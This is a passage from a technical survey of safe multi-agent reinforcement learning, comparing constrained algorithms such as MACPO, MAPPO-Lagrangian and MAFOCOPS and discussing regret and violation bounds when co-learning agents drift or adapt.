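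Gu and colleagues also designed MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds learned penalties for safety costs instead of solving a constrained problem for each agent. It still updates agents in random order but limits policy changes by *clipping*, which removes the incentive to make an action more than 20 per cent more or less likely. It doesn't need MACPO's matrix of second derivatives, whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MACPO as computationally demanding and MAPPO-Lagrangian as faster on most difficult tasks, but notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard constraints.

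### Experiments with simulated robots

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots in which different agents control different body parts. In the tasks with ant-like robots, each agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which the robot is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has toppled over. In the HalfCheetah tasks, the robot must keep 9 metres away from moving bombs. In another task, two robot arms insert a peg into a hole without touching forbidden areas. The cost limits ranged from 0.2 for one ant robot to 30 for the arms.

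Over five random seeds, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both started from unsafe policies and learned to meet the limits, with costs at or near zero. Three algorithms without constraints (IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO) largely violated them. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also earned more than unconstrained MAPPO. Neither constrained method earned more than HAPPO on any task. MACPO's costs fell more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. MAPPO-Lagrangian made only five gradient steps per update, which Gu and colleagues say can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training.

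These results show that the practical updates can work well, but they don't test the theorem, which requires a safe start and much smaller steps. In the walking tasks, the cost depends on where the robot's torso ends up, which every agent's movements affect. The agents can therefore change one another's costs, an effect the surrogate leaves out.

### MAFOCOPS and first-order updates

Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, argue that MACPO's approximations often produce infeasible updates, and that the recovery steps then waste samples. Their alternative, MAFOCOPS, first works out the ideal new policy without considering whether the agent's neural network can represent it. If $A^h$ is the reward advantage given the earlier agents' new policies and $A_c^h$ the cost advantage, the ideal policy is

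$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi^h(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A^h(s,a)-\lambda A_c^h(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ has a fixed maximum. A small β concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring actions, while a large β keeps it closer to the old policy. Zhao and colleagues fix β before training.

At the passage, suppose that p = q = 0.2, β = 0.5 and going earns 1 more than waiting. The expected cost of going is then 0.2. If the Lagrange multiplier on the cost is 2, the first robot's ideal probability of going rises from 0.2 to about 0.45. If the multiplier is 10, the probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.03.

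The program then trains the network to imitate the ideal policy using ordinary gradients, skipping sampled states where the policy has already moved too far and ending the update if the average divergence exceeds the trust-region limit. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent's ideal update is a convex problem, so the duality gap that affects joint problems doesn't arise at this step.

Zhao and colleagues use MACPO's bound to claim an approximate upper limit on how far an update can exceed the budget. A sharper inequality between total variation and KL divergence halves the coefficient, to 19,800 in the example above. But their proof has the same gap as Gu and colleagues' proof, because it also uses the advantage of one agent's own action in place of the joint action's. In addition, the limit applies to the ideal policy, which the network only approximates.

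Zhao and colleagues compared the algorithms on the same kind of walking robots, with five seeds and 10 million samples per task. They set each cost limit to half the cost that unconstrained algorithms incurred after a million samples, which gave limits of 25 to 50. All three safe algorithms met the limits, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. In the two-agent and three-agent HalfCheetah tasks, MAFOCOPS learned faster but reached similar final results. MACPO's performance declined in the six-agent ManyAgent Ant task, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its heavier computation.

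Zhao and colleagues also tested simulated robot hands, where MAPPO-Lagrangian was slow to reach the limits. In one task its cost then dropped suddenly, but it lost considerable reward. MAFOCOPS behaved similarly but recovered to an acceptable reward. They take the difference between MAPPO-Lagrangian and the other two algorithms as evidence that a worst-case bound matters. The comparison can't establish this, because the algorithms also differ in how they update their policies.

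### Constraints on every state

A team that meets a limit of 25 on total cost may still spend many steps in danger. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* keeps the one-at-a-time updates but requires a condition h(x) ≥ 0 in every state x, where h might be the gap between two robots minus a safe distance. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and known dynamics without randomness. Each joint policy has a *safety value*

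$$V_h(x)=\inf_{t\ge0}\;\gamma_h^{\,t+1}\,h(x_t),\qquad x_0=x,$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. The safety value is negative if the condition ever fails on the path from x. Otherwise it is zero, because discounting shrinks the positive margins towards zero.

The agents first learn to be as safe as possible, ignoring reward. In each state, they take turns choosing the action that leads to the highest safety value given the others' current choices. With ten agents and five actions each, they compare 50 options per state instead of almost 10 million joint actions. No choice lowers the safety value, so the process converges to a joint policy whose safety value no single agent can raise. The states from which this policy stays safe forever make up a *controlled invariant set*.

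The set of states from which the method guarantees safety may leave out some that a better-coordinated team could handle. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor where they can pass each other only if both move aside. If both are set to drive straight on, neither can prevent the collision by moving aside alone, so neither changes its policy. The method then excludes this state from the set, and the robots collide although a safe joint action exists.

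Each agent also has a second policy for earning reward. Inside the set, the agents again take turns, and each picks the best action that keeps the team inside, given the others' current actions. Outside the set, they copy the safety policy, so when the set grows, they already have safe actions in the new states and no agent can leave a teammate without a safe action.

The paper proves that this process converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, and notes that MACPO has no convergence guarantee. As with coordinate ascent, the agents can get stuck at an equilibrium with a lower return than another safe joint policy, because no agent can improve on it by changing only its own policy.

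For large problems, the paper proposes MADAC, which approximates both policies with neural networks. The paper reports that MADAC achieves higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods. However, the networks' estimates of which states are safe can be wrong, so the proof for exact calculations doesn't apply.

### Dividing responsibility for a shared violation

When agents share a cost, they also have to work out which of them should change its behaviour. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots carrying one load towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep going forward. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. Zheng and colleagues' method, SafeDiSTL, estimates each robot's influence on the violation and divides the cost accordingly.

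The method assigns a cost only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far in the episode, and the cost equals the excess. If a load overlaps an obstacle by 2, 5, 3 and 6 centimetres at successive steps, the costs are 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst overlap. At each step, the method estimates how much a small change in each robot's action would affect the episode's worst violation, including delayed effects. It then assigns each robot a cost in proportion to its influence, scaled so that the average equals the team's cost. For example, if three robots' influences are in the ratio 6:3:1 and the team's cost is 3, the robots receive costs of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9. The penalty weight on cost still depends on the whole team's violation.

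This calculation measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction. A robot pushing the load away from the obstacle can therefore be assigned as much of the cost as one pushing it closer, which Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation. The method also needs either a simulator through which the program can compute gradients or many extra simulations to estimate them.

They trained each method with six seeds on a task in which three agents push a load around obstacles to a goal. The table shows the percentage of test episodes without a violation, followed by the percentage that also reached the goal.

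| Obstacles | MAPPO, no constraint | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 / 8.8 | 9.1 / 0.0 | 33.4 / 7.0 | 82.0 / 35.6 |
| 2 | 4.5 / 2.5 | 8.0 / 0.0 | 22.8 / 4.5 | 55.4 / 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 / 1.0 | 7.5 / 0.0 | 21.2 / 2.2 | 17.4 / 3.5 |

MACPO never reached the goal and violated the constraint in over 90 per cent of episodes. Its theorem limits expected cost and doesn't rule out violations in individual episodes, but this is a poor result for a method designed to stay safe throughout training. SafeDiSTL did much better with one or two obstacles, but with three it violated the constraint more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

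In a traffic task, all three constrained methods kept congestion in a central area to a similarly low level. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4 per cent as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 47.6 per cent for MACPO and 42.5 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Dividing the cost may not explain all of this gain, because SafeDiSTL also applied a cost for new worst violations, while the other two methods used an ordinary per-step cost. SafeDiSTL has no theorem that limits violations during training.

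### When a team member stops following its policy

Even a valid training guarantee depends on the agents later following the policies they learned. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the weaknesses of safe teams and describes MACPO among other algorithms. An attacker could alter what a robot observes or take control of its actions, which might endanger teammates that learned to rely on it.

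Three pairs of policies at the passage have the same expected cost of 0.1 but differ greatly in how much harm one compromised robot can do. Each robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it goes.

| Policies | Total reward | Cost if the first robot always goes | Cost if the second robot always goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = q ≈ 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| p = 1, q = 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

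The pair with the highest reward is also the most vulnerable, because its safety depends almost entirely on the second robot's restraint. All three pairs would appear equally safe in a test of the uncompromised team. If either robot may be compromised, each must keep to the 0.1 limit that applies beside an outsider, which reduces the total reward to at most 0.2.

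## Guarantees that assume the other agents change slowly

A robot at the passage that knows nothing about the other robot's next policy must keep its own probability of going at or below 0.1. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which studies learning problems with a single state, recounts a general result that Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009. If constraints can change arbitrarily between rounds, no method can make both its shortfall in reward and its constraint violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Designers can avoid this limit by assuming that the other agents change slowly.

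### A limit on each increase

Suppose each robot can see the other's current policy and neither raises its probability of going by more than d per update. If the second robot's current value is q, its next value q′ is at most q + d. The first robot can therefore choose any next value p′ with

$$p'\le\frac{0.1}{q+d},\qquad\text{because then}\qquad p'q'\le\frac{0.1}{q+d}\,(q+d)=0.1 .$$

With q = 0.2 and d = 0.05, the cap on p is 0.4, compared with 0.5 if q never changed.

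If both robots follow this rule from p = q = 0.2, p and q rise to 0.25 and then 0.30. The cap is then about 0.286, so both values fall, eventually settling near 0.292 with an expected cost of 0.085. Without an allowance for each other's next move, the same robots reached 0.333 and exceeded the budget. The allowance leaves about 0.015 of the budget unused, or about 0.003 if d is 0.01.

The proof uses only the first robot's cap and the second robot's limit on increases. The first robot can therefore use the rule beside an outsider, as long as it knows how fast the outsider's q can rise and is free to cut p by any amount. Suppose d = 0.05, p = 1 and the outsider has just raised q from 0.05 to 0.10. The cap drops to 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67. If the first robot cuts p to that value while q rises to 0.15, the expected cost is 0.1. If it can cut p only to 0.95, the expected cost is 0.1425.

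The limit of d must therefore apply only to increases. A trust region like MACPO's restricts movement in both directions and could block the cut. (If both robots follow the rule, the one with the lower probability never needs to cut by more than d, and its cut is enough to keep the pair within budget.)

### Windows and restarts

A robot that can't read the other's policy has to estimate q from whether the other robot went in recent meetings. A *sliding window* uses the last W meetings and ignores older ones. If q rises by at most d per meeting, then with 95 per cent confidence the next q exceeds the window's average by at most

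$$\frac{1.22}{\sqrt W}+\frac{d\,(W+1)}{2}.$$

A longer window W reduces the sampling error term, 1.22/√W, but increases the term for the age of the data, d(W + 1)/2. Their sum is smallest when W is about (1.22/d)^{2/3} meetings.

With d = 0.0001, the best window is about 530 meetings and the margin is about 0.08. If the window's average is 0.2, the first robot can go with probability up to 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36. With d = 0.05, the best window is 8 meetings and the margin is 0.66, so the cap for the same average falls to about 0.12. At that speed, the rule is hardly better than assuming nothing about q, unless the robots share their policies.

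*Restarting* is a simpler way to forget. At fixed intervals, the agent discards everything it has learned. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added restarts to a version of Q-learning that favours actions it has rarely tried. In simulations with abrupt changes and no safety constraint, the method earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts.

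Restarts also change the agent's own policy abruptly, and other learners then have to adapt. Radanovic and colleagues note that a human partner might react badly to such changes. They instead compute a policy from each of several windows of different lengths and use the average. The policy then changes gradually, and the regret bound is of the same order as with restarts.

### Variation budgets

Theorems about longer tasks usually limit the total change instead of the change per update. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, define a variation budget for K episodes of H steps each. In terms of costs, it is the sum $B=B_r+B_c+B_P$, where

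$$B_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\big|c_{k+1,h}(s,a)-c_{k,h}(s,a)\big| ,$$

$$B_P=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_{k+1,h}(s'\mid s,a)-P_{k,h}(s'\mid s,a)\big| ,$$

and $B_r$ has the same form as $B_c$, with rewards in place of costs. For an agent surrounded by other learners, these are the rewards, costs and transitions of its induced environment.

If the second robot at the passage moves q from 0.2 to 0.5, it uses 0.3 of the cost budget, whether in one jump or in 300 steps of 0.001. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents this as an advantage, because one definition covers both gradual and abrupt change. It is a weakness for safety, because the jump can endanger the first robot at the next meeting.

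When the environment changes, a single fixed policy is a weak standard of comparison. *Dynamic regret* compares the agent with the best safe policy $\pi_k^*$ for each episode:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_k(\pi_k^*)-J_k(\pi_k)\big).$$

The sliding-window calculation suggests that if the environment drifts by B/K per episode on average, the smallest achievable error per episode is proportional to $(B/K)^{1/3}$, which adds up to $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ over K episodes. Mao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these exponents in general, even without a safety constraint. In their worst case, the environment changes abruptly at intervals, so nothing the agent has learned remains useful.

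The best policy can change quickly even when the variation budget is small. Suppose the left and right aisles of a warehouse alternate as the better route, with a reward difference of only 0.001. The rewards barely change, but the best policy switches completely each time. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, therefore add a second budget, $B_*$, for the total movement of the best policies. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) also tracks both kinds of change and calls them complementary.

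A variation budget is not enough when a single constraint covers the whole learning period. In an example from *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022), an agent can use an action in at most half of T rounds. Each use earns 1 in the first half, and then the reward changes once, by Δ. If the agent has used the action at least T/4 times by then, the reward may rise, and the agent should have saved more uses for later. If the agent has used it fewer times, the reward may fall, and the agent should have used it more in the first half. In either case, the agent can lose TΔ/4 even though the environment changed only once. The CMDP results avoid this problem by defining the best safe policy separately for each episode.

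### Bounds for constrained problems

Wei and colleagues combine restarts with a Lagrange multiplier. Their method for finitely many states divides learning into frames of $K^{0.6}/B^{2/3}$ episodes, or 1,000 episodes when K = 100,000 and B = 1. At the end of each frame, the agent updates the multiplier and resets its estimates to the most favourable values possible, so it treats every action as highly rewarding and perfectly safe until new data show otherwise. At the passage, the robot would act after each restart as if going never led to a collision.

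The theorem nevertheless guarantees zero violation, because it uses the weak total, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The method uses a slightly tighter limit than the real one, so that cautious episodes make up for the excess. K must also be large enough. For the passage, with a total drift of 1, the stated condition requires about 3 × 10⁴² meetings, though this condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary. In a changing grid world, Wei and colleagues' method met the constraint. A method that allowed for drift but had no constraint failed to meet it, as did one that had a constraint but assumed a fixed environment.

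Ding and Lavaei update the policy directly and periodically reset it to choose all actions with equal probability. If both robots at the passage reset at the same time, each would go with probability 0.5 and the expected cost would be 0.25. Their theorems require the designer to know either how much the constraint drifts within each restart period or a margin γ by which some policy can meet the constraint in every episode. The passage has such a margin, γ = 0.1, because the first robot can always wait.

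*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the strong total instead. It measures drift as C, the distance of each episode's expected rewards and costs from one fixed set of reference values, summed over all episodes. Both regret and violation grow at most like √K + C. However, regret is measured against a single fixed policy, and the theorem assumes that transition probabilities never change, so the other agents may affect rewards and costs but not the agent's next state.

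Their method assumes the lowest costs consistent with the data and with C, so overestimating C makes it allow more unsafe policies and worsens the violation bound. Underestimating C doesn't harm the violation bound but can increase regret. In the passage rule, by contrast, overestimating d makes the robot more cautious.

The table omits logarithms and factors such as the number of states. "Linear" problems may have infinitely many states, but a fixed number of known features must describe their rewards, costs and transitions.

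| Result | Knowledge of drift | Regret | Total violation | Can safe episodes offset unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, finite, with known margin γ | B and B∗ | K^(2/3)·(B + B∗)^(1/3) | Same | Yes |
| Ding and Lavaei, linear | B and B∗, plus γ or the drift per period | K^(3/4)·(B + B∗)^(1/3) | Same | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, finite | B | K^(4/5)·B^(1/3) | 0 for large K | Yes |
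| Wei and colleagues, finite | None | K^(8/9)·B^(1/3) | 0 for large K | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, linear | B | K^(3/4)·B^(1/4) | Same, or 0 with a tighter limit | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, linear | None | K^(7/8)·B^(1/4) | Same, or 0 with a tighter limit | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, finite, fixed transitions | C or none | K^(1/2) + C | Same | No |

When B is unknown, Wei and colleagues divide learning into blocks and use a different guess at B in each. A separate learner picks the guesses and favours those that scored well. A block that violated the constraint is scored only on how close it came to satisfying it, while other blocks are scored mainly on reward. The search takes place on the real system, so the agent also has to act on the bad guesses. Stradi and colleagues instead keep about log₂ K copies of their method for K episodes (20 copies for a million episodes), each with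 its own guess at C, and choose one copy per episode. To set the penalty for violations, they need a lower bound on how far the best policy can stay below the limits.

### From step sizes to a budget

A designer who controls another agent's step sizes can calculate a variation budget from them. Suppose the second robot changes q by at most η/√k after episode k. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is at most 2√K, the cost budget is at most 2η√K. With η = 0.1 and K = 10,000, this bound is 20. Because q stays between 0 and 1, the robot can reach this total only by reversing direction many times, as learners that cycle do.

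In a longer task with rewards and costs between 0 and 1, a shift of total variation e in the other agents' joint policy changes each induced reward and cost by at most e, and the induced transition probabilities by at most 2e in total. Over H steps, the shift uses at most 4He of the budget. Shifts proportional to 1/√k again give a budget of order √K, and the next table shows the resulting bounds. A bound of order K or more guarantees nothing, since regret and violation can't grow faster than K.

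| Bound | Order when B grows like √K | Growth of B at which the bound guarantees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| K^(2/3)·B^(1/3) | K^(5/6) | K |
| K^(3/4)·B^(1/4) | K^(7/8) | K |
| K^(3/4)·B^(1/3) | K^(11/12) | K^(3/4) |
| K^(4/5)·B^(1/3) | K^(29/30) | K^(3/5) |
| K^(7/8)·B^(1/4) | K | K^(1/2) |
| K^(8/9)·B^(1/3) | K^(19/18) | K^(1/3) |

The bounds for unknown budgets, in the last two rows, guarantee nothing. Wei and colleagues state that a method based on convex optimisation reduces $K^{7/8}$ to $K^{3/4}$ for linear problems. If the power of B stays the same, the full bound would be of order $K^{7/8}$. The other bounds stay below K if $B_*$, where it appears, also grows no faster than √K. But $K^{29/30}$ is barely below K. The agent needs about a billion times as many episodes to halve the average regret per episode that this bound allows.

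The $K^{4/5}$ theorem also requires the drift to be spread evenly over the frames. Steps proportional to 1/√k violate this condition because they put too much of the drift at the start. Equal steps of η/√K throughout learning satisfy it and give a budget of the same order. If the steps shrink like 1/k, the budget grows only like log K and every bound in the table stays below K. If the steps have a constant size that does not depend on K, the budget can grow like K and every bound fails.

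A co-learner that changes slowly can still have a large C. If q is 0.2 in the first half of the episodes and 0.8 in the second half, the variation budget is only 0.6, but C is 0.3K. If q is instead within 1/√k of its limit in each episode k, C is at most 2√K. The bound of Stradi and colleagues is therefore useful when the other agents settle, but much less useful when they keep drifting slowly. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* examines whether regret and strong violation can depend on drift in the constraints alone. Bounds of that kind would help when other agents' rewards fluctuate but their effect on safety is steady.

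### Limiting the violation at every step

A small bound on total violation still allows occasional large violations. *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* (Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach, 2023) limits the violation at each step t to a constant divided by √t, so after 10,000 steps the violation is at most a hundredth of that constant. Whenever the agent's current decision violates some constraints, the agent learns the size of each violation and the direction in which it would shrink. It then moves so as to reduce the violations at a set rate.

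The theorem requires the constraints to change by no more than a multiple of 1/t at step t, so a co-learner that takes steps of 1/√t changes too fast. It also requires later safe sets to be consistent with past corrections. If the first robot at the passage has exceeded the budget with p = 0.5, the second robot must never become so cautious that p = 0.6 would be safe. Co-learners that sometimes back off can easily break this condition. Kolev and colleagues tested the method on two-player games with a shared constraint and report that the results agree with the theory.

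### When the agent causes the drift

So far, the budget has depended only on the other agents. If they react to the learner, it also depends on the learner's method. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021) points out that this happens when agents learn simultaneously.

Suppose each restart by the first robot provokes the second into moving q by a total of r. With the usual frame length of $(K/B)^{2/3}$, the first robot restarts $K^{1/3}B^{2/3}$ times. The budget has to cover all the drift that these restarts provoke:

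$$B\ge r\,K^{1/3}B^{2/3},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad B\ge r^3K .$$

With r = 0.2, the budget is at least 0.008K, the first robot restarts at least every 25 meetings, and $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ is at least 0.2K. A larger budget makes the robot restart more often, which causes more drift. The assumption of slow change is then circular, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Some guarantees assume a limit on the other agent that holds whatever the learner does, such as a cap on its step size. Radanovic and colleagues study a learner that knows the true transition rule and sees its partner's policy after each episode. The partner may react to the learner in any way within the cap. If the partner's policy never changes by more than a constant multiple of $K^{-\alpha}$ between episodes, where $K$ is the number of episodes, regret grows at most like $K^{1-3\alpha/7}$ for $\alpha$ up to 7/4. For example,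 equal steps of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ ($\alpha = 1/2$) give a bound of order $K^{11/14}$. At $\alpha = 0$, where the partner's steps need not shrink at all, they show that no efficient method is likely to make regret grow more slowly than $K$, based on a standard conjecture about the difficulty of finding patterns in noisy data.

One paper's bound includes a penalty for relying on old data, which is proportional to the partner's influence on transitions multiplied by its largest policy change. Mao and colleagues instead count how many times the partner changes its behaviour in some state. If this count grows like √K, their bound on regret grows like $K^{5/6}$. The count suits partners that update rarely, but a gradient learner may change its policy slightly in every episode, and each change adds one to the count, however small. Neither paper includes a safety constraint.

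A limit on how strongly the other agent responds can also break the circle. Suppose that q moves by at most β for each unit of movement in p, in addition to a drift $B_0$ of its own. If the first robot keeps p at 0.1/q and q never falls below 0.2, then p moves by at most 2.5 for each unit of movement in q. The total drift therefore satisfies

$$B\le B_0+2.5\,\beta B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad B\le\frac{B_0}{1-2.5\,\beta}\quad\text{if }\beta<0.4 .$$

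With β = 0.2, the interaction can at most double the drift. If q can fall to 0.1, p can move ten times as fast as q, and β must be below 0.1.

In *two-timescale learning*, the agents learn at deliberately different speeds. If one robot's steps shrink like $k^{-0.9}$ and the other's like $k^{-0.6}$, the slower robot's total movement grows only like $K^{0.1}$. The faster robot's environment is then almost fixed, and every bound in the table of budgets is below K. The slower robot's partner changes quickly but predictably, since it stays close to its best response to the slower robot.

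The choice of speeds is not neutral. If both robots want to go and the faster one uses all the remaining budget, it keeps q near 0.1/p. The slower robot finds that raising p hardly increases the expected cost, because the other gives way. It can continue until p = 1 and q = 0.1. Each increase causes a small violation before the faster robot responds: a step from 0.2 to 0.201 raises the cost to 0.1005. The designers also have to agree on which robot is slower, which they can't do with an outsider. (An actor-critic algorithm may update its own parts at different speeds too, but that doesn't slow down the other agents.)

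Research on *time-varying games* avoids the circularity by counting only changes in the game itself as drift, not changes in the players' policies. The players must all use suitable learning methods. *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) proves that such players converge to a Nash equilibrium if the game settles down to a *strictly monotone* one, which implies that there is at most one equilibrium. Under a stronger version of this condition, the players stay close to the equilibrium even if it keeps moving. The passage game isn't strictly monotone if each robot earns 1 for going and loses more than 1 in a collision, because "only the first goes" and "only the second goes" are both equilibria.

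*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that adapts to changes in the payoffs without knowing their size in advance. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) uses the sum of squared payoff changes, which can be much smaller than a variation budget. If the change in round k is 1/√k, for example, the changes over 10,000 rounds add up to almost 200, while their squares add up to about 10. These theorems concern rewards and equilibria, and don't limit a separate safety cost.

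### Checking the assumption during operation

A monitor that sees only the other robot's actions can't confirm that the robot is within a variation budget. Suppose the other robot picks q = 0.19 or q = 0.21 at random before each meeting. Its actions have the same probabilities as with a constant q of 0.2, so no test can tell the two cases apart. But the changes use up 0.01 of the budget per meeting on average, or 0.01K in total. This drift does no harm if p doesn't depend on it.

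Larger and rarer changes are easier to detect. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* describes methods that store a model for each mode of behaviour and use statistical tests to detect when the environment has switched modes. These methods can detect a change only after it has begun to affect the data. Suppose p = 0.5 and q jumps from 0.2 to 0.5. Even a sequential test that is given both values of q, with about one false alarm per 10,000 meetings, needs roughly 40 meetings to detect the jump. The robots collide about ten times in that period, but the budget allows four collisions.

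Past data also can't rule out a jump in the next meeting. Ding and Lavaei leave the automatic detection of drift in constrained problems to future work. Inspecting the other agent's software, or enforcing in code its limit on increases, is more reliable but requires the cooperation of whoever runs that agent. Without that cooperation, a monitor can still make the first robot return to p = 0.1 after an alarm, but it can't prevent the violations that occur before the alarm.

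## Regret guarantees against opponents that adapt

Theorems about *regret* can give a learner a guarantee even if it knows nothing about how fast the other agents change. They compare its total reward with what one fixed policy would have earned over the same period. The comparison may keep the other agents' behaviour as it was or allow for how they would have responded to that policy, and a policy can look perfect under one comparison and terrible under the other.

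### Tit-for-tat and the two kinds of regret

Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the actions of the learner and its opponent in round t, and let u be the learner's payoff. Over T rounds, *external regret* is

$$R(T)=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a,b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

*Policy regret* replaces the recorded action $b_t$ in the first term with $b_t(a)$, the action the opponent would have taken in round t if the learner had always played a:

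$$P(T)=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a,b_t(a))-u(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

The two are equal if the opponent ignores the learner.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous action.

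| Learner's policy | Opponent's actions | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Cooperates once, then defects | T + 4 | 0 | 2T − 4 |
| Always cooperate | Always cooperates | 3T | 2T | 0 |

Over 100 rounds, the defector earns 104 and the cooperator earns 300. The defector still has no external regret, because defecting was the best reply to each of the opponent's recorded actions, even though the opponent defected only in response to the defector.

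No learner can keep both regrets low against this opponent. Each round in which the learner cooperates adds at least 1 to its external regret, since defecting would have earned 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. A learner with low external regret therefore almost always defects. Tit-for-tat then almost always defects too, so the learner earns little more than 1 per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

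Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, state this incompatibility as a theorem, but the example they describe doesn't demonstrate it. In the example, a player earns 1/2 for repeating an action it has just used twice, 1 for switching to a different one, and 0 whenever its previous two actions differ. They argue that low policy regret requires repeating one action forever. But a player that changes its action every second round also averages 1/2, and its regret is low by both measures. No such strategy exists against tit-for-tat, so the theorem still holds.

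A learner can still achieve low policy regret if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues describe a method from 2012 that divides time into blocks longer than m and repeats one action throughout each block. With blocks of 10 rounds against tit-for-tat, a block of defection earns at most 14 and a block of cooperation earns at least 27, so an ordinary learner that compares blocks learns that cooperation earns more. However, the learner also has to try dangerous actions for a whole block, which is a drawback for safety.

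Arora and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use *stable* methods with low external regret, such as multiplicative weights, whose policies hardly depend on the last few rounds. However, the theorem uses a weaker definition of policy regret that changes only the learner's last m actions. Two such learners in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting. They have low regret in this sense because brief cooperation would hardly affect the opponent, although lasting cooperation would triple their rewards.

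Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that an early change can affect an opponent's play long after m rounds. Their measure lets every player respond to the whole history, and the comparison policy may also respond and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, but in the worst case regret grows in proportion to T. Liu et al. prove that low regret requires limits on the players' memories and on how much the comparison policy varies. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) uses a related measure that compares a learner with the best strategy it could have followed from the start of the game.

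### Benchmarks that are too flexible

When an episode has several steps, even low external regret can be impossible. Liu, Wang and Jin prove this in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), using a game with one state and two actions per player. Each episode lasts H steps, and the learner earns a reward of 1 if it matches the opponent's action at the last step. The opponent draws a new random sequence of H actions for each episode, so every learner earns the reward half the time on average.

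A fixed policy chosen in hindsight can do much better if it may depend on history, because it can use the opponent's first H − 1 actions to look up the last one. With H = 20, there are 524,288 possible openings, so hardly any repeat in 1,000 episodes. The best such policy therefore earns almost 1,000, while the learner earns about 500. Over K episodes, regret grows at least in proportion to min(K, 2^H), even if the opponent reveals its sequence after every episode.

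This opponent doesn't respond to the learner, and no learner could have predicted its choices. The result is mainly a reason to use a less flexible benchmark, such as the best *Markov* policy, which depends only on the current state and step. Liu, Wang and Jin give a method whose regret against that benchmark grows like √K, even if the opponent's policies depend on history. Their method requires the opponent to reveal its policy after each episode.

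The exponential bound returns if the learner sees only actions. Suppose another robot gives way at the end of an episode only if the learner has made one secret sequence of 20 left and right turns. Some Markov policy makes those turns, but there are about a million possible sequences, and the learner may have to try most of them. Liu, Wang and Jin prove a similar bound for an opponent that only picks one of H Markov policies at random each episode.

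They also prove that the computation can be infeasible even if the learner knows the game and the opponent's short list of policies, and sees which policy the opponent used. In that setting, no efficient algorithm is likely to achieve low regret against the best Markov policy.

The exponential factor is smaller if the agents interact only briefly. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) studies episodes in which only one block of consecutive steps has unpredictable transitions. Its method chooses a plan for the whole block at once. With two actions available at each step, a block of 5 steps has 32 possible action sequences, compared with about 10¹⁵ for an episode of 50 steps.

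### Opponents with long memories or changing rules

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret in games with states. The opponent may respond to the learner's current policy as well as earlier ones, as if the learner announced its policy before each episode.

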